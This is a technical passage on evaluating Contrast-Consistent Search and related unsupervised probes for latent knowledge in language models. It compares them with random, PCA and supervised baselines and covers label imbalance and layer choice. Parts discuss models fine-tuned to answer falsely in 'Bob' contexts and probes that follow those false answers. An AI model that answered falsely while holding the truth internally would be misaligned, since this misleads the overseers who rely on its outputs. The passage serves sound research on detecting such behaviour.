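Mallen and colleagues used random probes in a setting where the sign rule matters much more. Their fine-tuned models answer truthfully when the prompt names "Alice" and make errors when it names "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's answer is one higher than that of the correct sum. They drew random probes from the unit sphere, set each probe's sign using Alice's easy questions, and tested the probes on Bob's hard ones.

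Choosing the sign on Bob's questions could hide the failure that this experiment is meant to detect. On questions where Alice's and Bob's labels differ, a probe that follows Bob's false answers perfectly has an AUROC of 0 when scored against the truth. Reversing its sign would change that to 1, so the probe would appear to track the truth perfectly. If the sign is fixed on Alice's questions instead, a score below 0.5 still shows that the probe tends to follow Bob's false answers. Mallen and colleagues found that supervised probes that did well on Alice's easy questions often did worse than random on Bob's hard ones, especially probes on later layers.

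Under the sign rule, random probes no longer get a bonus for scoring far from 0.5 in either direction, so they can average above 0.5 only if the side that means "true" on Alice's easy questions also tends to mean "true" on Bob's hard ones. That would reflect how the model arranges its activations, so a trained probe shouldn't get credit for transferring equally well.

Canavan and colleagues later adopted the random probe as a baseline too. For CCS, PCA and random probes, they choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. They also do this for supervised probes when all the training examples belong to one class. A supervised probe normally learns its sign from the labels, but it can't when all the labels are the same, so the random probe would otherwise have an advantage over it.

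In experiments with unbalanced training sets, the random probe provides a fixed reference level because its direction doesn't depend on the training examples. If CCS falls below that level when nearly all the examples have the same answer, training has made the probe worse than one with a random direction.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining 128 or 256 random probes into one. Because each probe has an arbitrary sign, adding them up could cancel them out. One version therefore adds them one at a time, reversing any probe that disagrees with the current combination on at least half of the training questions. This aligns the probes without using labels, but the sign of the combination is still unknown. On datasets built to mislead unsupervised methods, such combinations sometimes did better than the alternatives, but not reliably.

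## Comparing against principal component analysis and clustering

A random probe doesn't use the data, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Principal component analysis (PCA) is harder to beat because it is fitted to the same contrast pairs as CCS, but without the CCS losses. In the original CCS experiments, PCA came within one or two points of CCS on average.

### Running PCA on contrast differences

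After the usual mean subtraction, the researcher computes the contrast difference d = φ⁺ − φ⁻ for each question. PCA then finds the unit vector v that maximizes the average of (v · d)². Because the differences already have mean zero, this average is their variance along v, so v is the top principal component. A question gets one answer if v · d is positive and the other if it is negative. The reversed vector −v gives the same variance, so PCA has the same sign ambiguity as CCS and needs the same sign rule. Burns and colleagues call this method CRC (TPC), for contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component.

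The two round clouds from the previous section, with standard deviations of 1 and centres 4 apart, show why this can work so well. The variance along the line between the centres is 5, with 1 coming from the spread within each cloud and 4 from the distance between the centres. The variance in any perpendicular direction is 1. With enough questions, PCA therefore finds the line between the centres and gets about 98% accuracy, however many dimensions the clouds fill.

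One weakness of PCA is that variance depends on scale. As Burns and colleagues explain, a network could use larger numbers along some direction and shrink them again in later layers without behaving any differently. They therefore also tried a bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two tight groups:

loss = (variance of the scores below zero + variance of the scores above zero) / variance of all the scores

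Rescaling a direction changes the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. A single Gaussian cloud has a loss of about 0.73, while the line between the two centres in the example has a loss of about 0.37. The search starts from 20 random directions, improves each one, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Another option is k-means, which sorts the differences into two groups. It assigns each difference to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and PCA performed similarly in all their experiments.

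The baseline should use the same layer as CCS, but how researchers choose that layer also matters. Canavan and colleagues take the activations for both CCS and PCA from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K problems. This may give CCS a small advantage, because another layer could be better for PCA.

### Two versions of the same comparison

Burns and colleagues published two versions of their results. The table has the accuracies from version 1.

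| Model | CCS | PCA | Bimodal search | CCS minus PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 | −2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.5 | 76.8 | +2.0 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 59.9 | 60.7 | +1.8 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 | +4.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | +3.8 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 69.2 | 69.8 | +2.0 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 76.7 | +18.7 |

In version 2, the average for PCA rises to 70.1% and for the bimodal search to 70.2%, while CCS stays at 71.2%. The lead of CCS over PCA therefore falls from 2.0 points to 1.1.

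The reason for the change isn't clear, but it may involve rescaling, which the appendices of the two versions describe differently. Version 1 divides each entry of the activations by its standard deviation, whereas an appendix in version 2 describes dividing by the activations' average length. This could matter a lot to PCA, since stretching some entries more than others can change which direction has the most variance. But a different rescaling should also have changed the CCS results, at least slightly. Perhaps only the description changed, and the new PCA figures have some other cause.

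PCA beats CCS on RoBERTa in both versions, by 2.5 points in version 1 and 3.6 in version 2. If we treat the five margins in version 1 as a sample, the average lead of CCS has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead could easily disappear on another set of models.

T0 is the big exception, where PCA trails CCS by 18.7 points in version 1 and 12.3 in version 2. PCA's accuracy on T0 also varies greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 13 points. But the bimodal search, which also doesn't use the CCS loss, nearly matches CCS on T0. So PCA seems to do worse there because it selects for large variance, not because it lacks a rule about negation.

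Burns and colleagues found that CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA when they added absurd answers to the prompts. The bimodal search also casts some doubt on this result, because its accuracy rose from 79.3% to 83.1% with the same change, while PCA's fell from 78.3% to 76.0%. Robustness to the absurd answers therefore doesn't depend on the CCS loss.

### The case that contrast pairs do most of the work

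Burns and colleagues take the success of PCA as a sign that truth is a salient feature, one that accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues cite a more sceptical reading by Scott Emmons, who noted that the simpler methods are 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS. On this view, most of the accuracy comes from writing each question with both answers and subtracting the averages, after which almost any standard method can find the direction.

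The percentages slightly overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because guessing would also be 70% as accurate as CCS. Measured from the 50% accuracy expected by chance, PCA's improvement is 91% of CCS's in version 1 and 95% in version 2. Measured from calibrated zero-shot prompting, which averaged 67.2%, it is half of CCS's in version 1 and nearly three-quarters in version 2. Emmons's conclusion still holds after these adjustments, but they allow the CCS loss a larger role.

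PCA and CCS also have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Let X be the score that a direction gives to the "Yes" version of a question, and Y its score for the "No" version. PCA maximizes the variance of X − Y:

Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

Here E means the average over questions. Mean subtraction makes E[X] and E[Y] zero, so the last term disappears. Expanding the square leaves

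Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The third adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. A question with scores of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. With scores of 2 and 0 it contributes 4, and with 2 and 2 it contributes nothing. Nora Belrose came up with this decomposition.

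PCA is not motivated by consistency, but taking differences between contrast pairs already favours opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues' statement that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely is therefore true of its motivation but not quite of its mathematics. The close results show that the CCS loss adds little to the consistency that PCA already favours, not that consistency is useless.

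Emmons also suggested that CCS's small lead over PCA might come from its learned constant, since PCA always places its threshold at zero. But the constant doesn't affect a CCS probe's answers, so it could only matter by changing which weights training finds.

His suggestion to compare the methods by AUROC is still good, because a threshold of zero can be wrong for both. Suppose a probe has found the right direction, and the differences centre on +1 for "Yes" questions and −1 for "No" questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", mean subtraction moves the two centres to +0.2 and −1.8. More than a third of the "Yes" questions then fall below zero, and accuracy is only 69%. The AUROC is still above 0.99, because mean subtraction doesn't change the order of the scores.

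### How often CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For two methods with 90% accuracy, this is 82%. The observed agreement was higher than the independent figure in every case they tested.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because questions differ in difficulty. If two methods both get the easier half of a dataset right and guess independently on the rest, each is 75% accurate. The formula predicts 62.5% agreement, but they agree on 75% of the questions. A stricter test would compare CCS with PCA on questions of similar difficulty, or measure the angle between their directions.

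On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and k-means were at least as accurate as CCS across layers when the prompts had no added distractions. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that k-means always varied much less than CCS between runs. Some of that difference comes from how they reported CCS, because they included all 50 random starting points, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

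### When another feature varies more than truth

PCA has no way to prefer truth over another feature that varies more. Suppose each contrast difference has just two coordinates. The first is +2 if the right answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No", so its variance is 4. The second is +1 for long questions and −1 for short ones, so its variance is 1. Question length has nothing to do with the answer. Along a direction at an angle θ from the truth coordinate, the variance is

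4 cos²θ + 1 sin²θ

The variance is largest when θ is zero, so PCA returns the truth direction and classifies every question correctly. If the second coordinate is instead +3 or −3, its variance is 9, and the formula becomes 4 cos²θ + 9 sin²θ, which is largest at 90 degrees. PCA then sorts the questions by length, and its accuracy falls to 50%, although truth is as easy to read from the first coordinate as before. Without labels, the second result looks better because the two groups are further apart.

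Question length can appear in the differences even though both halves of a contrast pair contain the same question. Commenters on the post by Farquhar and colleagues worked out how. A model may have a direction that depends on a combination of two features, such as "the question is long and ends in Yes, or is short and ends in No". For a long question, only the "Yes" version has this combined feature, and for a short question, only the "No" version does, so the difference between the halves indicates length. If long and short questions are equally common, half of the "Yes" versions and half of the "No" versions have the combined feature, so subtracting each group's average doesn't remove the information about length.

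CCS does not reliably avoid this problem. In the second version of the example, the halves score +1 and −1 along the truth coordinate, and +1.5 and −1.5 along the length coordinate. With unit-norm weights, truth gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a CCS loss of about 0.07, while length gives 0.82 and 0.18 and a loss of about 0.03. Larger weights can push both losses towards zero, so the loss eventually stops distinguishing between the two features, but early in training it favours the one with more variance. Farquhar and colleagues inserted such features into prompts and confirmed that real probes can follow them.

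### What the CCS loss can add

The CCS loss does sometimes help, and the variance formula suggests how. PCA rewards both confidence and consistency, but enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that along one direction the two halves of each pair always score 2 and −2, in either order, so the variance of their difference is 16. Along another direction, each half scores 3 or −3 independently of the other. Half of the pairs are then inconsistent, but the variance is 9 + 9 = 18, so PCA ranks this direction higher, whereas CCS would penalize it heavily.

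Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found large differences between the methods on Llama-2-7b. They read activations at either the answer word or the full stop after it. The CCS figures here are medians over different random starts.

| Dataset | CCS at answer | PCA at answer | CCS at full stop | PCA at full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
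| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

Replacing CCS with PCA barely reduces accuracy when the activation is read at the answer word. One token later, PCA is close to chance on three of the five datasets, while CCS still gets more than 90%. The original CCS experiments mostly read the activation at the answer, so they may have been unusually favorable to PCA.

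Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two CCS losses. Accuracy on these five datasets was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. This is surprising if CCS works because of the logic of negation, which the consistency loss encodes.

Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction with little variance. Every score there is close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5, and the two probabilities in each contrast pair add up to about one even if the direction means nothing. The confidence loss pulls the probe away from such directions and towards the top principal components of the activations themselves, rather than those of the contrast differences. On IMDb, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first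 component.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency should be relative, meaning that the sum of the two halves' scores should be small compared with how much the scores vary. They built two methods on this idea, both of which compute a direction directly, without random starts. At the full stop token, both methods scored between 93% and 99% on the three datasets where PCA failed. So using the contrast pairs better than PCA does can matter a great deal at some token positions, but this doesn't require the CCS loss.

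### Why a low loss does not identify truth

Even a perfect CCS loss says nothing about which feature a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Take any yes-no classification of the questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions in one class and 0 for the others, and consider a probe with

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's final answer is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. The probe therefore has a total loss of zero and sorts the questions by whether they have an even number of letters.

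This works because the loss compares only the two halves of each question and doesn't measure whether answers to different questions are consistent. A set of 100 questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible classifications, and each has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes, using the symmetrical version of the loss. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the halves of a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer and leaves the loss unchanged. Doing this for selected questions can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

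Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss. When there are many more questions than entries in the activation, a linear probe can produce only a tiny share of the possible classifications. These probably don't include whether a question has an even number of letters, unless the model happens to represent it. But a linear probe can still follow any feature that the model represents in a suitable way, and the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to follow truth rather than another such feature.

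With few questions, even this restriction has little effect. A training set of 400 questions has 800 activations, fewer than the 1,024 entries in each UnifiedQA activation. Unless the activations are unusually redundant, a linear probe with large enough weights can fit nearly any classification of those questions with almost no loss. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned even to be consistent.

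Held-out questions are a better test, and CCS often does badly on them. In the random-probe experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, its loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss from assigning a probability of 0.4 every time. The probes had overfitted their training data and were too confident. They often rated both versions of a question as true, or both as false. Removing weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the test loss much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat.

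Accuracy stayed high because the answer depends only on which version gets the higher probability. If a probe gives 0.99 to the true version and 0.90 to the false one, its answer is right, but its loss is about 1.6, eight times that of the constant answer. A CCS probe can therefore be accurate without being consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works by finding a feature that is consistent under negation.

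## Setting the supervised ceiling

Prompting, random probes and PCA show how much accuracy a researcher can get without the CCS loss. A supervised ceiling shows how much more is possible with correct labels, but different ways of using the labels can give ceilings ten points apart on the same dataset.

### Logistic regression on contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues use logistic regression as their ceiling. For each question, they join the two normalized activations of the contrast pair end to end, so two vectors of 1,024 numbers become one of 2,048. The probe then computes

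P("Yes") = σ(w₁ · φ⁺ + w₂ · φ⁻ + b)

where σ is the sigmoid, w₁ and w₂ are two sets of weights, and b is a constant. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the probe gives to the golden label. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer costs 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

The probe trains on 60% of each dataset, usually 600 questions, and its accuracy on the held-out 40% is the ceiling.

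| Model | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 86.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 89.8 | 7.7 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 83.7 | 12.5 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 77.6 | 90.5 | 12.9 |

A supervised probe on GPT-J gets 78.1% accuracy, so the unsupervised result of 61.7% doesn't show that the model barely represents the answers. Across the five models, having labels cuts the average error rate from 28.8% to 16.3%.

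That doesn't mean CCS missed 12.5 points' worth of the model's knowledge. Logistic regression has twice as many weights, and it can use them for something CCS can't do. Its score (leaving out the constant) is equal to

u · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) + v · (φ⁺ + φ⁻)

with u = (w₁ − w₂)/2 and v = (w₁ + w₂)/2. The answers from CCS depend only on the difference between the two activations. The sum mostly reflects the question itself. If long questions in some dataset usually had the answer "Yes", logistic regression could use their length to raise its accuracy without judging any answers. Canavan and colleagues avoid this by giving their supervised probe the same form as CCS, a single direction applied to the difference.

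The ceiling also doesn't limit methods that aren't probes. A figure caption in the CCS paper calls it "the ceiling of all possible methods", but calibrated zero-shot prompting matches it on T0, with both at 90.5%.

### Matching the ceiling to the method

Ideally, the supervised probe differs from the method under test only in having labels. It should use the same layer, token position, inputs, training questions and test set.

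Three of the supervised probes that Mallen and colleagues trained read the last token of the prompt, before any answer appears, while CCS and PCA read the answer token in each half of a contrast pair. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from the activations the probes read instead of from the use of labels. For a fair comparison, they also trained logistic regression on the joined activations of contrast pairs. They caution that the answer position lay outside the text used to fine-tune their models, so results for contrast pairs depend on how well the fine-tuning generalized.

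The layer matters for a similar reason. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger added distracting text after the answer and found that CCS's performance on GPT-J depended heavily on these last tokens. The last layer may keep only what the model needs to predict the next token, and so lose the information about truth. However, logistic regression still did well at that layer, which Roger couldn't explain, so a supervised probe could still find the information there.

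Mallen and colleagues use validation questions to pick the earliest layer whose AUROC gets at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to that of the best layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, they pick the first one that reaches 0.88. Picking the layer with the best test accuracy would inflate the ceiling.

An unsupervised method and its supervised ceiling can be trained on different questions, which is easy to miss. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all ten datasets together, its accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 84.8%, narrowing the gap to the ceiling from 7.7 points to 5.0. But the ceiling still came from probes that were each trained on one dataset, and a supervised probe trained on all ten might have improved as well.

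Even preprocessing can cause a mismatch. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of problems in the first public code, reports that this code normalized the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test questions influenced the averages. It adds that rescaling matters a lot with even slight regularization, a penalty on large weights. If the activations along some direction are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, and a penalty on squared weights becomes a hundred times larger. The same penalty can therefore suppress a direction in one probe and leave it usable in another whose activations are scaled differently.

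Sometimes researchers give the ceiling extra information on purpose. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. In the few-shot ceiling, they labelled the opinions "indeterminate", and they trained the supervised probe to output 0.5 for them. The unsupervised methods received no information about which statements were opinions. The gap between these methods and the ceilings therefore reflects the lack of this information as well as the lack of true-or-false labels.

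### Why a ceiling can be too low

A supervised probe can miss information simply because it has too few examples. Take the two round clouds from earlier, with standard deviations of 1 and centres 4 apart, and suppose they fill 1,024 dimensions. The best direction gets 98%. A simple supervised probe estimates each centre from the labelled questions and uses the line between the two estimates. With n labelled questions, half from each cloud, the error in that line has a squared length of about 4 × 1,024/n. Its angle to the best direction is then given by

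cos θ = 4 / √(16 + 4 × 1,024/n)

and its accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ), as before.

| Labelled questions | Accuracy of the supervised probe |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 600 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

The activations contain the same information in every row. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, so the loss from having only 600 questions may be smaller than this. Even so, the measured ceiling is better understood as a lower bound on what a linear probe could read.

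Regularization affects the ceiling too. The joined activations have 2,048 entries for UnifiedQA and 8,192 for GPT-J, so many directions can usually fit the labels of 600 questions perfectly. A penalty on large weights helps choose among them, but the probe fits noise if the penalty is too weak and can't use small differences if it is too strong. Mallen and colleagues used up to 4,000 training examples, which helps, but they fixed the penalty at 0.001, which may not suit every dataset. Choosing the penalty on validation questions would be safer.

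A linear probe can also fail because the answer isn't linearly readable. Suppose two coordinates of the activations have the same sign when the answer is "Yes" and opposite signs when it is "No", with all four sign combinations equally common. Neither coordinate alone predicts the answer, and no weighted sum of the two separates "Yes" from "No", but a small nonlinear network could do so perfectly. Using such a network as the probe would raise the ceiling, though it might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations.

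### When training teaches the task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra flexibility added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, which is a good argument for a linear ceiling.

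Testing a truth probe requires changing the control task so that the random labels depend on something that recurs across questions. If each question gets its own random label, nothing in the training set helps with new questions, so every probe scores about 50%. In a dataset of statements about cities, for example, a researcher could give each country a random label and test the probe on new cities in the same countries. If the probe did well, its accuracy on the real labels would be weaker evidence that the model had already represented truth.

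Fine-tuning on golden labels makes this problem worse, because it changes the model itself. Shrivastava and colleagues found that golden fine-tuning gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, and mostly nothing at all. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels prevented the collapse, but the larger training set still didn't help. (They didn't test internal coherence maximization at this size.)

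Their explanation is that larger runs probably teach the model something new instead of only drawing out what it knows. This is plausible, but the two-cloud example shows that a ceiling can also rise because more labels make it possible to locate an existing feature more precisely. We can't tell which of these happened from accuracy at two training sizes.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, try to separate them with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. They used checkpoints that the developers of the language model OLMo had released from different stages of its training. Two checkpoints had the same 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems, but when training rewarded correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Models with equal accuracy before reinforcement learning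 can therefore have very different ceilings after it.

They also assigned rewards at random, regardless of which answers were right. One checkpoint still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even when random tokens replaced the maths questions, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. An improvement like this is hard to attribute to learning the task from labels.

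However, 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and finding the best run requires labels. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can show that a model can reach a certain accuracy, but a single run is unlikely to reach it, so they don't provide a dependable ceiling.

### Choosing a ceiling for the claim

The choice of ceiling can determine whether a method looks nearly perfect or mediocre. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 68% from few-shot prompting with golden labels, while *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports 78.1% from fine-tuning on 2,560 examples with golden labels. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though with different prompts. CCS scores 67%, which is about 1 point below the few-shot ceiling and 11 below the fine-tuning ceiling.

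| Ceiling | What the labels change | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | The direction of the probe | An unsupervised probe finds most of what is linearly readable |
| Golden few-shot prompting | The examples in the prompt | An unsupervised prompting method works as well as correct examples |
| Golden fine-tuning | The model's weights | Unsupervised labels can replace golden ones in training |
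| Training on fallible human labels | The prompt or the weights, with some wrong labels | The method beats the supervision people can actually provide |

Canavan and colleagues follow this approach, keeping golden few-shot prompting for the prompting methods and using a supervised probe for the other probes. Claims about fine-tuning need to state the number of labels, because matching golden labels at 2,000 examples doesn't imply matching them at 30,000. Shrivastava and colleagues say that nearly closing the gap with fewer than 3,000 labels is not a very high bar on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K.

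Human labels don't set a true ceiling, because a method can be more accurate than they are. In Alpaca, each training pair has one person's judgement, while the test labels are majority votes among four people. Fine-tuning on the single judgements gave 65.5% accuracy, which internal coherence maximization slightly exceeded. On the author-gender task, human annotators labeled only 60% of the test examples correctly, about 20 points below the model with golden labels. A method could therefore beat the annotators on that task and still miss much of what the model knows.

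Whether human errors lower the score depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large training set, so the trained model can be more accurate than its labels. But if the labelers share a misconception, the model can learn it too, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

### Where the model answers falsely

A ceiling measured on truthful answers may not apply where the model answers falsely, since training it to give wrong answers might have erased the right ones. Mallen and colleagues checked this using models trained to make errors when the prompt names "Bob". They trained logistic regression on the final-layer activations from Bob's prompts, using the correct labels, and tested it on held-out questions. The correct answer was almost as easy to read from Bob's prompts as from the truthful "Alice" prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.862 compared with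 0.867.

The probe might recover the truth by reversing Bob's errors. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth on hard questions, which is close to chance, but only 0.26 on the squaring task. A supervised probe could turn that 0.26 into 0.74 by reversing every answer. This could explain some of the readability in Bob's prompts.

A probe trained only on Alice's prompts cannot learn that trick. The best such probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, still reached 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. Although this score is lower, it is stronger evidence that the model represents the correct answer in both contexts.

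The original CCS experiments provide similar evidence. An absurd question-and-answer prefix disrupted UnifiedQA's output but left the answer readable in its activations. The supervised ceiling was 89.8% without the prefix and 90.1% with it.

Neither experiment used a model that had learned to answer falsely through ordinary training. Mallen and colleagues deliberately kept their fine-tuning light by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They warn that the result may not hold for every language model. More extensive training could plausibly do more damage to the representation of the right answer.

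## Keeping labels out of the unsupervised method

A supervised ceiling uses ground-truth labels by design. CCS trains without them, but a researcher can still let labels influence the result, for example by using them to balance the dataset or pick the most accurate layer. Someone who has only unlabelled questions can't do either, and may get lower accuracy than the published result.

| Decision | How labels can influence it | Check | Fair alternative |
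|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Selecting equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers | Retrain with 80%, 90% and 99% of the answers the same | Use questions at the rate they naturally occur |
| Threshold | Assuming an even split because the labels show one | Report AUROC beside accuracy | Give every method the same estimate of the split |
| Layer | Picking the most accurate layer | Report the accuracy at every layer | Fix a middle layer in advance |
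| Prompt | Picking the most accurate prompt | Report the spread across prompts | Average over all prompts |
| Training run and stopping point | Keeping the most accurate run or checkpoint | Compare it with the run that has the lowest loss | Fix the training length and choose runs by loss |
| Datasets | Keeping only those where a supervised probe succeeds | Report results with and without the filter | List the datasets in advance |

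### Unequal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets. True and false statements are always equally common, because every contrast pair has one of each. But if "Yes" is the right answer more often than "No", mean subtraction removes some of the information about truth.

Suppose a truth direction gives +1 to every true statement and −1 to every false one, and "Yes" is right for a share q of the questions. The "Yes" versions then average 2q − 1 and the "No" versions average 1 − 2q. After mean subtraction, the contrast difference is 4(1 − q) when "Yes" is right and −4q when "No" is right, so its variance is

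16q(1 − q)

The variance is 4 with an even split, 2.56 at 80/20, 1.44 at 90/10, 0.16 at 99/1, and zero when every answer is the same. Question length had a variance of 1 in the earlier PCA example, so PCA would switch from truth to length when more than about 93% of the answers were the same, even though the model would represent truth as clearly as before.

In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, Angsten and Hays (2023) tested how much label imbalance matters. They took some of the models and datasets from the original CCS experiments and removed questions with one of the two answers to reach each chosen split. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they fell considerably once it reached 10/90. CCS was surprisingly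 robust on some datasets, but Angsten and Hays still consider the losses large enough to seriously hamper its use.

Part of the fall in accuracy could come from a misplaced threshold. In a toy example by Angsten and Hays, "Yes" is right for a third of the questions, and accuracy is only 66.7% even if CCS finds the right direction. But the fall in AUROC probably means that CCS found a worse direction, since mean subtraction can't change the order of the scores along a fixed direction.

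Dropping questions also makes the training set smaller. If there are 300 questions with each answer, an 80/20 split keeps 300 with one answer and 75 with the other, or 375 of the original 600. A balanced set of 375 would be the right control. However, Burns and colleagues found that CCS often does well with far fewer questions, so size is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%, using Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. CCS and PCA did significantly worse after training on only correct solutions than on a balanced set. After training on only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as on the balanced set or better.

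The formula doesn't predict this, because it treats the two extremes alike. The model may rate some wrong solutions as much more plausible than others, but rate most correct solutions about equally. The variation among wrong solutions would then remain after mean subtraction and could still point towards truth. Comparing the spread of a supervised probe's scores on correct and wrong solutions would test this. In any case, a researcher who tests a 90/10 split should also test 10/90.

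Imbalance is likely in some intended uses of these methods. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "no". Canavan and colleagues built a test of this kind from sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained with labels on an easy number-comparison task exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach about 0.75 with balanced training data.

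Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, to guess the labels and then rebalancing the training set. This may not help much. Suppose 90% of the correct answers are "Yes" and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both "Yes" and "No" questions. The correct answer is then "Yes" for about 97% of the questions it marks "Yes" and 69% of those it marks "No". Taking equal numbers from the two groups gives a training set that is still about 83% "Yes".

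Calibrated zero-shot prompting and a threshold of zero after mean subtraction both suit an even split between "Yes" and "No" answers. If there is outside evidence that about 10% of the answers are "Yes", every method can predict "Yes" for the 10% of questions it scores highest. This requires an estimate of the split but no labels for individual questions. Without a good estimate, AUROC is the safer measure.

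### Choosing a layer

A model with 32 layers gives a researcher 32 chances to find an accurate probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports CCS's accuracy at its best layer and shows that accuracy varies a lot between layers. A user without labels wouldn't know which layer to pick.

Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using the last layer. For the three models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever of the two generally gave the lower CCS loss. Using the last layer lowered accuracy somewhat, because middle layers did better on T5 and UnifiedQA.

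Mallen and colleagues' Earliest Informative Layer rule picks the first layer whose AUROC is at least 95% of the way from chance (0.5) to the best layer's AUROC. If layer 20 has the best AUROC, at 0.90, the cut-off is 0.88, and the rule picks layer 14 if it scores 0.89 and no earlier layer reaches 0.88. The small loss in AUROC is worth accepting because probes on later layers more often follow the model's false answers. If even the best layer scores below 0.5, no layer qualifies and they use the middle one.

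Calculating an AUROC requires labels. Mallen and colleagues take them from the same kind of questions they train the probe on. In their main test, these are easy questions in truthful contexts, where people could check the answers. This is reasonable if such questions are available, but using these labels means the full procedure is no longer unsupervised, even when the probe is CCS.

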